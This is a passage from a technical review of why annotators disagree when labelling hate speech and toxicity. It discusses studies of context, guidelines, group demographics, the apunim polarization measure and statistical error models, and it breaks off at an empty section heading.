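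People given the same instructions can interpret them differently. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2024), in *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*, compared annotations of Reddit threads from experts, crowd workers, ChatGPT and lists of toxic words. The task was to mark individual inappropriate words, such as slurs and swear words, rather than judge whether a whole comment was harmful. The three experts, who were the researchers themselves, all annotated the same 39 threads. Two marked such words regardless of context, while the third considered whether the writer meant to offend somebody.

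The two strict readers agreed well with each other (kappa 0.81), but the third reader agreed less with them (0.59 and 0.57). The third reader marked 310 words, compared with 167 and 201 for the others, partly by including neighboring words such as "comments" in "shit comments". Barbarestani and colleagues classify most of the experts' disagreements as differences in interpretation or in how long a passage to mark. But the instructions defined inappropriate language as words that people generally recognize as inappropriate, which "comments" is not, so at least some of the third reader's labels were wrong by that definition. With only one loose reader, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the loose way of reading and how much from the person.

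Barbarestani and colleagues examined 29 cases in which two of the five crowd workers disagreed with the other three. They attributed 24 to subjective interpretation, 3 to workers marking the group under attack, 2 to difficult language and none to error. As with other close readings, labels that look defensible may still have been slips. The expert and crowd majorities differed on another 62 words, all of which the experts had marked and the crowd had not. Random slips would have produced differences in both directions, so the experts probably had a lower threshold for marking a word.

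Agreement also depended on the size of the unit of text. The crowd and the experts agreed on whether the text contained any inappropriate words for 92% of comments and 98% of threads. People who disagree about which words are inappropriate can still agree that a thread contains at least one, especially when researchers have picked the threads for their toxic vocabulary.

### Why an agreed rule can still be wrong

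High agreement shows that annotators understood and followed a rule, but it is not evidence that the rule is right. Suppose one team must label every comment containing a slur as hateful, while another must exempt speakers who use a slur for their own group. Members of each team could agree almost perfectly with one another, while the two teams gave opposite labels to the exempted comments.

Real rules differ in which groups they protect. *HateDay* (2024), a collection of tweets from a single day, takes a prescriptive approach and counts the German tweet "Greens are vermin" as hateful, with politics as the target. The tweet would not count as hateful under a rule that protected only groups such as religions and ethnicities. The annotators for *HateDay* practiced on batches of 100 posts until their agreement (alpha) reached 0.7 before labeling the main sample. Because they had to reach that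 level before starting, their agreement isn't evidence that the tweets have an obvious right answer.

A written rule doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), annotators relabeled hate speech data under the United Nations definition, with added standards for telling hateful, offensive and normal posts apart. Their alpha was only 0.52, lower than for sentiment (0.71) or the stance a text takes on a topic (0.68). This result isn't directly comparable with that of Röttger and colleagues, who used two labels rather than three, but the boundary evidently remained unclear. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that experts may differ even when they apply criminal law.

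Röttger and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that no guidelines can cover every case and that long ones require training. They also note that whoever writes the guidelines must pick one belief to enforce, perhaps at the expense of marginalized people who had no part in writing them. For Röttger and colleagues, the advantage of a written rule is that outsiders can see it and object to it, which they couldn't do with 20 private standards.

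What a split means also depends on the kind of question annotators were asked. If they were applying a rule, a split shows that some of them misapplied it or that the rule has a gap, and the team can investigate which. If they were giving their own views, the split may itself be a finding, though mistakes can still cause one. Most teams remove the split in either case. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that used a majority vote, 27 that brought in extra annotators, 8 that held meetings and 9 that discarded disputed items.

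### Showing what came before

In *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021) relabeled 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, this time showing annotators the preceding comment, known as the parent. They give the example of "Keep the hell out", which may seem toxic on its own but replies to the question "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" Ten annotators had originally labeled each comment without seeing the parent. Xenos and colleagues showed the parent to five new annotators per comment and compared the share in each group who found the comment toxic.

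When annotators could see the parent comment, the share who called a comment toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.2% and rose for 9.6%. One commenter asked who "they" are and whether all Chinese people look alike to the other writer. Without context, 70% of annotators called this toxic. None did when they saw the parent, which accused immigrants of having destroyed the environment in their own country, because the reply then reads as an objection to prejudice. For another comment, "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", context raised the share from 37% to 80%.

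Xenos and colleagues infer that context usually makes comments seem less toxic, but the different panel sizes would produce much of this pattern even if context had no effect. Suppose every annotator has a 2% chance of calling a comment toxic, with or without the parent comment. A panel of ten is then about twice as likely as a panel of five to include someone who calls it toxic, so the score would fall in about 17% of cases and rise in about 9%. The new annotators were also different people, selected for high accuracy. A cleaner design would use panels of equal size and assign annotators at random.

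If each comment gets a single yes-or-no label, adding context leaves 94.7% of the labels unchanged, so missing context doesn't explain most toxicity judgments. It could still explain a large share of the splits, because most comments in the collection were unanimous and had little room to change. The comparison can't settle this because it measures how many people objected to a comment, not whether an evenly split comment became less divided.

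### Treating ambiguity and disagreement separately

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to measure ambiguity and disagreement separately and then give each its own remedy. Their annotators marked a range of toxicity ratings they would accept instead of choosing one. A wide range shows that a person is unsure, so the average width of the ranges is the comment's ambiguity score. If people's ranges overlap less than ranges of that width would by chance, the comment gets a high disagreement score.

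The experiment used 50 short comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and about five annotators labelled each comment in each of three conditions. One group saw only the comment, and another also saw the comment it replied to. A third group saw the comment with five extra guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing their own disagreements. Under these guidelines, for example, statements about policies rather than people are not toxic, while demeaning or condescending statements probably are.

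Context reduced the ambiguity score by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of comments, and the guidelines reduced the disagreement score by 11.2% for the tenth with the most disagreement. Both effects were statistically significant, while the guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity and context had none on disagreement. This fits the idea that the two problems need different remedies, but each tenth contained only five of the 50 comments. Comments with extreme scores also tend to score closer to average when labelled again, with or without context or guidelines.

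Across all 50 comments, context reduced ambiguity but raised disagreement by 3.5%, an increase that was not significant at Chen and Zhang's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.026). They suggest that once people learn what a comment was about, they may discover that they disagree on what counts as toxic. Guidelines had no significant effect across the whole set. The guidelines were either narrow, like the one on policies, or themselves open to argument, since people can disagree about what is condescending. Chen and Zhang also simulated applying context only to the most ambiguous comments and guidelines only to the most disputed of the rest. Average uncertainty fell slightly, but not significantly.

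These ambiguity and disagreement scores don't match the usual distinction between ambiguous and subjective items, because the width of a range reflects only the ambiguity that annotators notice. If one annotator assumes that "They should all be put down" is about refugees and another assumes that it is about dogs, each may mark a narrow range with complete confidence. The comment would then score low on ambiguity and high on disagreement, although one more sentence of context would settle its meaning.

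### Letting annotators argue

Discussion gives annotators a chance to notice what they missed. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied discussion using two tasks that don't involve harmful content. In one, crowd workers decided whether Amazon reviews that had split earlier annotators three to two were sarcastic. In the other, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, with an official definition to consult.

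Each group had three workers, one of whom disagreed with the other two. They exchanged arguments in a text chat over two rounds. Then each privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Schaekermann and colleagues counted a case as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. Some groups lost a member, leaving one worker on each side. The analysis covers 308 groups in all.

Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members blamed their disagreement on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. Other things being equal, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower if everyone in a group blamed personal taste than if nobody did, and about 77% lower for each of the other two reasons. However, the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so a group may have called the case a matter of taste because it had failed to agree after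 two rounds of argument.

Some workers in the task about people and places said the definition had settled their argument, while some in the sarcasm task complained of having no definition. Yet groups were no less likely to resolve sarcasm cases. They were also no more likely to resolve a case when the two sides had highlighted the same words as evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues use a similar overlap in HateXplain to argue that annotators disagree about thresholds. If that were generally true, overlap should make disputes harder to settle, though sarcasm may be a poor guide to hate speech.

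Agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that anyone was wrong before it. Some workers reported that others had pointed out details they had missed. But groups were also more likely to resolve cases when some members wrote much more than others, and a worker who gives in to the most talkative member produces the same unanimous result as one who recognizes a mistake. Private final votes and the "irresolvable" option reduce this pressure without removing it. The workers had also been told they could earn a bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer. With harmful content, the person who gives in may be the only one who recognized an insult to their own group.

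### Are hate and offence the same question?

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that much of the disagreement about hate speech comes from confusing it with offence. Offence is a personal reaction. An American is more likely than a European to be offended by the burning of a US flag, and neither reaction is mistaken. Sexism and racism, they say, depend on stereotypes that a society shares. Researchers can catalogue those stereotypes, so whether a statement draws on one is a question of fact for a given culture and period, even if the statement upsets no annotator.

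A statement can be hateful without offending its readers. Cercas Curry and colleagues give the example of "women need to be protected", which many people take as kind although it implies that women are weaker. Annotators who say it is not sexist may not recognize the stereotype, or they may recognize it but agree with it and not want to call their own opinion sexist. Accepting both "sexist" and "not sexist" as equally valid labels would then mean treating ignorance or prejudice as a legitimate perspective.

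They recommend separate labels for hate and offence. Annotators looking for hate should say whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, and teams should recruit subject experts or people who have experienced the prejudice in question. Annotators without that experience should be able to say so. They think guidelines can't replace this experience, and cite a finding that white annotators were worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism.

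HateXplain combines the two concepts by making annotators choose between "hate speech" and "offensive", even for posts that were both. Muhumuza and colleagues attribute the many splits between these labels to different thresholds. Another possible explanation, based on Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument, is that some annotators were answering a question about stereotypes and others a question about how bad the post felt. Asking annotators both questions separately would show which explanation is right.

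Researchers who call their approach perspectivist want to keep every annotator's label throughout training and testing. Among them, Kralj Novak and colleagues regard hate speech as inherently subjective and ask why a machine should find a correct answer where people can't agree on one. Röttger and colleagues likewise hold that there is no single objective truth about what is hateful, although some beliefs are more widely accepted than others. On this view, appealing to a society's norms does not settle the dispute, because members of the society disagree about what its norms are and someone must decide whose version counts.

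Perspectivists can make the same reply about lived experience. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, starts from the hypothesis that members of a targeted community often disagree about whether a text with a slur is hate speech. If so, recruiting annotators from that community would still produce split labels. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that norms are unclear in borderline cases, that belonging to a targeted group doesn't make someone a reliable judge, and that it may be impossible to find the right annotators for every item.

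The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A team can keep all the labels without counting them equally, and it has to know who gave which label if it wants to give more weight to people who recognize a stereotype. In practice, perspectivists don't accept every label either. Kralj Novak and colleagues monitored their annotators and treated those who systematically disagreed with the others as performing poorly, although these annotators might have had a different standard.

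Cercas Curry and colleagues have good reason to say that a sincere, stable answer can be wrong. This can happen with any question that relies on a definition, and "does this text use a stereotype about women?" is better defined than "is this offensive?" Their stronger claim, that disagreement about hate isn't subjective at all, needs evidence that well-informed people agree when asked the narrower question. The alpha of 0.52 under the United Nations definition does little to support this, though those annotators were still choosing between hateful and offensive as if a text couldn't be both.

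### What each change should do to a split

The table gives the expected result if a split had only one cause. A split with several causes should respond partly to more than one change to the labelling task.

| Change to the task | Noise | Ambiguous item | Subjective item | Mislabelled item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again | Many change sides | Some change sides, unless each notices only one reading | People keep their labels | Slips disappear, but misunderstandings of the rule persist |
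| Give a detailed rule | Slips continue, perhaps less often | Split remains unless the rule says how to read such items | Split closes, but private opinions stay the same | Wrong labels become rarer if the old rule was unclear |
| Show the context | Little change | Split closes if the context settles the meaning | Split remains | Little change unless the error came from a misreading |
| Let annotators discuss | People withdraw their slips | People discover the other reading, but may not agree on which is right | Split remains unless someone gives in | Split closes if someone points to the rule and the others accept it |

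## Comparisons of annotator groups

Researchers can use repeated labelling to check whether annotators stand by their labels, and compare groups to see who is on each side of a disagreement. Suppose five men rate a comment 1 and five women rate it 5. Random slips would seldom produce this pattern, so the split probably has something to do with gender.

The match does not establish the cause of the disagreement. The women may have a stricter standard, they may recognize an insulting allusion that the men missed, or the men may be misapplying the instructions.

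### Four datasets that describe their annotators

Few datasets include information about the people who labeled them, so researchers who compare groups often reuse the same ones. For the largest of these, Kumar and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, according to *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024). Each batch of 20 comments went to one group of five raters, who also answered questions about their gender, politics, religion and other traits.

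Sap and colleagues, who had earlier made *Social Bias Frames*, collected the second dataset for *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022). Pavlopoulos and Likas describe it as fifteen posts rated by 641 people, which would be 9,615 ratings. But the data they analyze has 626 posts and only about 3,500 ratings, so the description seems to combine two parts of the study. The 641 participants were 85% white and 13% Black, and 59% liberal and 29% conservative.

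The other two are the parts of DICES, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) swaps their rater counts, giving 123 raters per conversation for DICES-990 and 70 to 76 for DICES-350. It also lists 43,050 and 72,103 "comments", but these are counts of ratings. The first is exactly 350 × 123, and the second is about 73 ratings for each of 990 conversations.

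| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments | 5 |
| Sap and colleagues (2022) | 626 posts | 5 or 6 |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | about 73 |

The results for DICES-350 confirm the correction. They include 19,093 ratings from men and 19,406 from women, which matches 61 men and 62 women if each rated 313 conversations. These 123 people apparently include the 19 whom the DICES team removed for low-quality work.

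### A trait that works in both directions

According to *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic.

These two effects can cancel out if an analyst pools the posts and asks only which group is stricter, just as the men's and women's ratings of the two jokes can.

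The two effects may also have different causes. Annotators who find an anti-Black statement less toxic probably understand it but judge it by a different standard. Those who object to a post in African American English may dislike what it says, but they may also misread an unfamiliar dialect or mistake friendly swearing for hostility. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

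### Groups with one peak each

Pavlopoulos and Likas propose a simple test of whether a trait explains the split on a single comment. The ratings as a whole must have more than one peak, and the ratings from each group must have only one:

nDFU(X) > 0, and nDFU(Xₖ) = 0 for every group k

Here X is the set of all ratings and Xₖ is the set from group k. If the combined ratings have two peaks and each group's ratings have only one, the groups must peak at different points, because single-peaked histograms that all peak at the same point add up to a histogram with a single peak there.

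They applied the test to news comments rated by African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and a control group. One comment that passed says that homosexuality and transgender sex "are deviations from normal human behavior". The LGBTQ annotators found it toxic, but the control group did not.

Another comment says that a man is "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". The control group found this toxic, but the African American annotators, who may have taken it as mockery of people who reserve the word "terrorist" for brown-skinned attackers, found it civil. If so, the split follows a known trait of the annotators but comes from two readings of a sarcastic remark. The split over the comment on homosexuality more plausibly reflects different standards for toxicity, since that comment's meaning is hard to mistake.

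With small panels, a comment can easily pass the test by chance. If three annotators rate a comment 1 and two rate it 5, an irrelevant trait that divides the five people three to two has a one in ten chance of separating the 1s from the 5s.

The test is too strict for large panels. If 29 of 30 LGBTQ annotators choose 5 and one chooses 1, their ratings have a tiny second peak, and the comment fails the test. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that groups in real data rarely have an nDFU of exactly zero, and developed a graded measure to replace the yes-or-no test.

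### How apunim compares real groups with random ones

The measure, apunim (short for "aposteriori unimodality"), combines evidence from many items because a few ratings on one item reveal little about a group.

The calculation starts with the items that are already polarized, which in the paper means an nDFU above 0.2. For each item, the program computes the nDFU of the ratings from one group, such as women, and then averages the results over all the items. Call this average P_group. The program also shuffles the ratings of each item into random groups of the same sizes as the real ones, 100 times over, and averages their nDFU to get P_random. Keeping the sizes equal matters because nDFU behaves differently with three ratings than with thirty. The score is

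apunim = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random)

If a trait separates the camps, each real group should be less polarized internally than a random mixture of both camps. P_group is then smaller than P_random, so the score is negative.

The paper states the opposite, that a positive score means lower polarization inside the group than in random groups, with the group's members agreeing with one another and disagreeing with outsiders. Its own example contradicts this. Men and women disagree about a misogynistic comment, with an nDFU of 0.62 for everyone, 0.10 for the women and 0.37 for the men. If random groups also averaged about 0.62, the formula would give both groups negative scores, −1.37 for the women and −0.66 for the men, even though both are less polarized than the random groups.

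The software's documentation contains the same contradiction. apunim's *Module Documentation* describes a positive score as "increased polarization due to group differences". In the *Usage Examples*, group A rates two comments low and group B rates them high, but the printed scores are negative (−1.35 for A and −1.78 for B). The software therefore seems to follow the formula, and the verbal explanation reverses the sign.

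Both of those scores are also below −1, which the paper gives as the minimum. When a group has a single peak on every item, its score is −P_random / (1 − P_random), which is below −1 whenever P_random exceeds one half.

Some doubt about the sign remains because the published results come from apunim 1.0.1 and 1.0.2, and the software has since changed (the current release is 1.0.6). The formula is still the best guide to what the numbers mean.

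### When apunim calls a difference significant

Even random groups of annotators differ slightly from one another, so Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use a t-test to compare a real group's score with the average score of 100 random groupings.

A t-test between a real group's score and the average score of random groupings is the wrong comparison, because an analyst can make almost any group significant by drawing more random groupings. Suppose the random scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the real group's score is 0.01 away from their average. About 80% of random groupings lie at least that far from the average, so the real group is unremarkable. But 100 draws estimate the average to within about 0.004, which makes the difference significant in the t-test (p ≈ 0.01). With 10,000 draws, a difference of 0.001 would be significant.

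A better test would count how many random groupings have a score at least as extreme as that of the real grouping. For the two comments in the documentation, about 3% of random groupings do, which gives a p-value of 0.03. The documentation shows p-values of 0.11 and 0.13. A t-test on 100 draws would have given values far below 0.001, so the software may not run the test that the paper describes.

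The program also shuffles ratings separately for each item, as if different people had rated each one, and a better test would not fix this. In DICES-350, the same raters judged many conversations. A few unusually strict people in a small group can make that group stand out on hundreds of items, while shuffling spreads their ratings across all the random groups. The program should shuffle people instead, keeping each person's ratings together.

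### What apunim found

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that ethnicity is the strongest and most consistent source of polarization. They also infer that very religious annotators agree with one another but disagree with everyone else, and that less educated annotators are more divided among themselves.

The last two conclusions depend on the sign. In Kumar's data, annotators who consider religion very important scored 0.05, and those who do not consider it important scored −0.08. By the printed formula, the less religious annotators were more united than random groups and the very religious more divided. Education has the same problem, since annotators with a bachelor's degree scored 0.04 and those with some college but no degree scored −0.03.

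Scores this small, positive or negative, reflect small differences. The denominator of the formula can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.05 means that the group's average nDFU differs from that of random groups by at most 0.05. If random groups averaged 0.4, a group whose labels always had a single peak would score −0.67. In the first version of the results, the largest score in either direction for any group in Kumar's data was 0.09.

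Groups defined by the same trait also often have scores with opposite signs. In Kumar's data, men scored 0.03 and women −0.03. If men and women formed two opposed camps, both would be more united than random groups, so their scores would have the same sign, as in the software's own example. Opposite signs mean that one group is more united than a random group and the other is more divided, so the trait doesn't cleanly separate the camps.

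Several findings changed when Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos revised the paper. In the table, "sig." marks scores they report as significant at the 5% level.

| Dataset and group | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Sap, Black annotators | −0.30 (sig.) | no score |
| Sap, white annotators | 0.14 (sig.) | 0.00 |
| Sap, women | −0.18 (sig.) | −0.24 (sig.) |
| Sap, men | 0.09 (sig.) | 0.09 (sig.) |
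| Kumar, Black annotators | 0.01 | 0.21 (sig.) |
| Kumar, white annotators | −0.04 (sig.) | −0.04 |
| Kumar, conservatives | 0.03 (sig.) | 0.06 |
| Kumar, liberals | −0.03 (sig.) | −0.04 |
| Kumar, religion very important | 0.05 (sig.) | 0.06 |
| Kumar, religion not important | −0.08 (sig.) | −0.11 (sig.) |

In Kumar's data, the number of significant groups fell from 29 to 7, probably in part because the revised scores use far fewer ratings (about 4,000 for gender, compared with about 80,000 before). The highest score in the revision, 0.53 for transgender annotators, comes from 31 ratings. The effect of ethnicity in Sap's data, the largest in the first version, has disappeared.

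The DICES scores for ethnicity barely changed, but they conflict with each other. Black annotators scored −0.04 in DICES-350 and 0.09 in DICES-990, both reportedly significant. Whichever sign indicates more agreement, these scores mean that Black annotators agreed with each other more than random groups did in one dataset and less in the other. The DICES-990 tables also contain rows evidently copied from DICES-350. In the first version, Latino annotators score −0.13 in one table and −0.003 in another.

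Women scored below zero and men above it in three of the four datasets, which is the most consistent pattern in the results. This may be because women really do agree with one another more than men do. Beyond that, the scores are too unstable to show that any particular trait drives polarization.

### Traits, wording and personal habits

Maurer and colleagues instead predict each individual rating. Their model uses the annotator's traits, measurable features of the text such as the number of slurs, and combinations of these. It also gives each annotator and each comment its own baseline, because some people rate everything high and some comments offend nearly everyone.

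With hundreds of possible effects, some will look important by chance. The model therefore pulls weak and uncertain effects towards zero. Maurer and colleagues keep an effect only if its 90% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, excludes zero.

They analyzed four datasets, including Kumar's. In two of the others, POPQUORN (offensiveness) and Measuring Hate Speech, no annotator trait survived by itself. Most of the surviving effects were features of the text, such as hateful words and negative sentiment. The rest were combinations of factors. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, but older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

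Such a search can easily mislead. For example, Hindu annotators seemed to rate posts with many slang words, misspellings and non-Latin characters as less hateful, but when Maurer and colleagues examined this pattern, they concluded that it was an accident of which annotators had received which posts.

The POPQUORN paper reported differences by race and age. Maurer and colleagues reproduced these differences, but none remained significant once they added the personal baselines.

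Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher than the reference group in the first model and 0.19 points higher in the second, but the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The dataset has 13,036 ratings from only 262 annotators, and fifty ratings from one strict person are not independent evidence of how that person's racial group rates. The original analysis was overconfident, but the second doesn't show that the groups are alike, because 262 annotators are too few to tell.

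Maurer and colleagues used the third dataset, D3CODE, to test whether their results would recur with different annotators. They randomly split its 4,309 annotators into two halves with similar backgrounds that had rated the same comments, and analyzed each half separately. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both. Some of the others may still be real, because an effect can narrowly pass the threshold in one half and narrowly miss it in the other. But a researcher with only one half could not have known which effects would recur in the other.

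"Care", a questionnaire score for how much people value protecting the vulnerable, was the trait that held up on its own in both halves. Combinations of traits and wording were also common. For example, women may give higher ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution, which fits Sap and colleagues' finding that a trait matters for some content but not other content.

In Kumar's data, the only annotator characteristics that held up on their own in all three samples were the answers to two questions about the comment itself: whether the annotator was fine with seeing it and whether it should be removed. These answers nearly restate the rating, since someone who wants a comment removed will usually also call it toxic, so the result does little to explain why another annotator disagrees. The answers would be more useful for catching mistakes, because a person who rates a comment "extremely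 toxic" but is happy to see it has probably misclicked.

Maurer and colleagues studied all ratings, not just those on polarized items, and they don't report how much of any split their effects explain. Their results are therefore mainly useful for suggesting what kind of explanation to look for. A claim such as "women rate this kind of insult higher" is more likely to hold than "women rate comments higher".

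### Group averages and individual views

Even a large difference between groups is a poor guide to how any one member will label an item. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men call a joke toxic, a far larger gap than most studies find. Guessing each person's label from their gender would still be wrong 30% of the time, and gender would account for only 16% of the variance in the labels, with the rest due to disagreement within each gender.

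Inferring a person's view from the average of their group is known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), among others, warn against it in annotation. Maurer and colleagues list the Orlikowski study among those that found no convincing evidence that adding annotators' demographic traits helps a model predict their labels, though other studies did find a benefit. If traits matter only for certain content, the benefit will depend on how much of that content a dataset contains, which could explain why the studies disagree.

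Pandita and colleagues directly measured how much people in the same political group agree. They used a sample of 5,000 comments from Kumar's data and a collection of YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. For each group, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha among its members and a matching coefficient between its members and everybody else.

| Group | YouTube, within group | YouTube, with others | Kumar, within group | Kumar, with others |
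|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Agreement is low both within and between political groups, whereas it would be high within each group if political camps explained the splits. Subtracting the agreement coefficient from 1 gives disagreement as a share of the level expected by chance. On the YouTube comments, disagreement between two Democrats was 82% of the chance level, and disagreement between a Democrat and a non-Democrat was 85%. Republicans disagreed with one another slightly more than with non-Republicans.

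This comparison looks at agreement on each comment separately, so opposite differences can't cancel out as they can in group averages. About half of the YouTube comments mention guns or abortion, which should have given politics a good chance to matter. But the raters' slips lower agreement both within and between groups, so the low figures don't prove that members of a party hold widely different standards.

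Smaller groups were less consistent. Democratic men agreed more with one another than with outsiders on the YouTube comments, but much less in Kumar's data. This may be because each comment in Kumar's data has only five raters, few of whom share both a party and a gender.

### Predicting what others find offensive

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected the YouTube ratings for *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. They aimed for twenty annotators per comment, with at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Each annotator said whether they found the comment offensive and whether members of the other two groups would.

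Such predictions can help identify the cause of a split. An annotator who finds a comment harmless but correctly predicts that Republicans will object has probably understood it as they do and judged it by a different standard. One who doesn't foresee the objection may have read the comment differently or know little about Republicans.

Annotators' predictions of how other political groups would react were often wrong. One YouTube comment called for Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" to go to prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to agree, but Independents did not. The groups' own reactions were not very similar either. Democrats and Independents agreed most, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.43.

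Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were the worst at predicting other groups' reactions. Pandita and colleagues applied other measures to the same collection and found that Democrats predicted Independents' reactions less well than Republicans did. In their results, the majority prediction agreed least with the majority reaction when Democrats predicted Republicans' reactions (0.25, compared with 0.33 when Republicans predicted Democrats'). No group predicted well, and the ranking evidently depends on the measure.

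In tasks like *Social Bias Frames*, annotators had to judge whether a post could offend anyone, so a "no" may reflect a mistaken prediction about other people's reactions rather than the annotator's own standard.

### Division within the targeted community

One response to these failures is to recruit annotators from the group that a comment targets. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* tested how much members of such groups agree about slurs that their communities have reclaimed. The study used 100 posts for each of three slurs, which target Black people, LGBTQ people and women. Six to nine members of the relevant community labelled each set.

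Their agreement was low on every question. When asked whether a slur was derogatory, they reached an alpha of 0.19 to 0.33, depending on the slur. They then judged whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the community, and alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20.

The researchers treat this disagreement as a sign that personal history shapes how people react to a slur, but some of it clearly comes from ambiguity. One user joked that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense, and they labelled the context differently. Other posts used the anti-gay slur to mean cigarettes, as people do in Britain, or the word for a female dog to mean an actual dog. The annotators could not see who had written a post or what it was replying to.

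The study is small, and its participants came from networks of AI researchers, so the team behind it doesn't claim that the results hold for whole communities. It also didn't include outsiders for comparison, so members of a community may still agree with one another more than outsiders would, and may notice insults that outsiders miss. But the results are evidence against treating a few members' judgments as settled answers.

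### How much of a split known traits explain

Annotators' group membership seems to explain very little of the disagreement over a typical polarized comment. Democrats and Independents disagreed with people outside their party only about three percentage points more than with people inside it, on the scale where 100% is chance, and Republicans showed no difference. Most of apunim's scores are close to zero, and the few large ones changed with the software or come from small samples. The race and age differences in POPQUORN were no longer statistically significant once the model included personal baselines.

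Annotators' traits can explain only part of their disagreement. In the repeated-labelling experiments, lasting differences between people accounted for only about a fifth of the disagreement on disputed offensive tweets, and in the Slovenian study for about two fifths. Gender or politics can explain at most this lasting part, since people don't change their gender or party between labelling sessions. The rest of the lasting disagreement is between people who give the same answers on a questionnaire about their traits.

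Annotators' traits probably explain more of the disagreement when a comment is about the trait itself, as with the remark on homosexuality or slurs aimed at women. But the evidence for this is limited to selected examples and effects that recur only about half the time. A researcher who suspects such a link should name the group and the kind of content in advance, then check whether the same difference appears across many comments and many annotators.

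## Statistical models that separate error from group differences

Known traits explain little of the disagreement, but annotators may still fall into groups that differ in ways no questionnaire covers. Their labels on many comments can reveal these groups, because members of a group deviate from the majority in similar ways, whereas careless annotators deviate unpredictably.

Suppose two people label the same 100 comments and each disagrees with the majority on 20. If both label carelessly, their disagreements should coincide on only about four comments (20% of 20), but if they share a standard, all 20 may coincide. An overlap somewhat above four is weak evidence of a shared standard, because everybody makes more mistakes on hard comments.

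### One true label per comment

The classic model of annotator error, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, makes no use of this overlap. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that every annotator has fixed error rates, such as calling a harmless comment toxic 10% of the time. A program estimates the true labels and the error rates in turn:

1. It takes the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels.
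2. It counts how often each annotator gives each label to comments of each presumed type.
3. It recalculates the true labels, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a comment's true label is t is proportional to

p(t) × π₁(l₁ | t) × π₂(l₂ | t) × …

Here p(t) is the share of comments whose true label is t, and πⱼ(lⱼ | t) is the probability that annotator j gives the label lⱼ to such a comment.

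In a hypothetical example, ten annotators label 100 comments without error. All ten label 40 comments toxic and another 40 harmless. The remaining 20 mock a religion that two of the annotators belong to. Those two label them toxic, and the other eight label them harmless.

The majority vote labels the 20 disputed comments harmless, so the program starts with 40 toxic comments and 60 harmless ones. By that standard, the eight annotators in the majority have made no errors, while the other two have wrongly called 20 of the 60 harmless comments toxic, an error rate of 33%. A disputed comment could be toxic only if eight perfect annotators had all missed it, so the program keeps its initial labels and stops. It rates the two dissenting annotators as poor workers with an accuracy of 80%, the same accuracy as two careless people who each mislabeled 20 unrelated comments.

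Because of their low rating, the model then gives the two annotators' labels less weight, even when they outnumber the others on a comment. Suppose they both call a new comment toxic and one of the eight calls it harmless. If the eight have an error rate of 2%, the score for "toxic" is 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.008, and the score for "harmless" is 0.6 × ⅓ × ⅓ × 0.98 = 0.065. The model gives "harmless" a probability of 89%, despite the two-to-one vote for "toxic".

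MACE, which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, models carelessness differently. It assumes that, on each comment, an annotator either gives the true label or "spams", choosing a label without regard to the comment. Each annotator has their own spamming rate and their own probability of choosing each label when spamming. In the example, ignoring MACE's priors, the best fit has the two believers spamming on a third of all comments and clicking "toxic" every time they do.

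*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modeling disagreement, points out that models with one hidden label per item attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items. These models also assume that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. A camp of like-minded annotators violates that assumption because its members' supposed errors all fall on the same comments.

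### One true label per group

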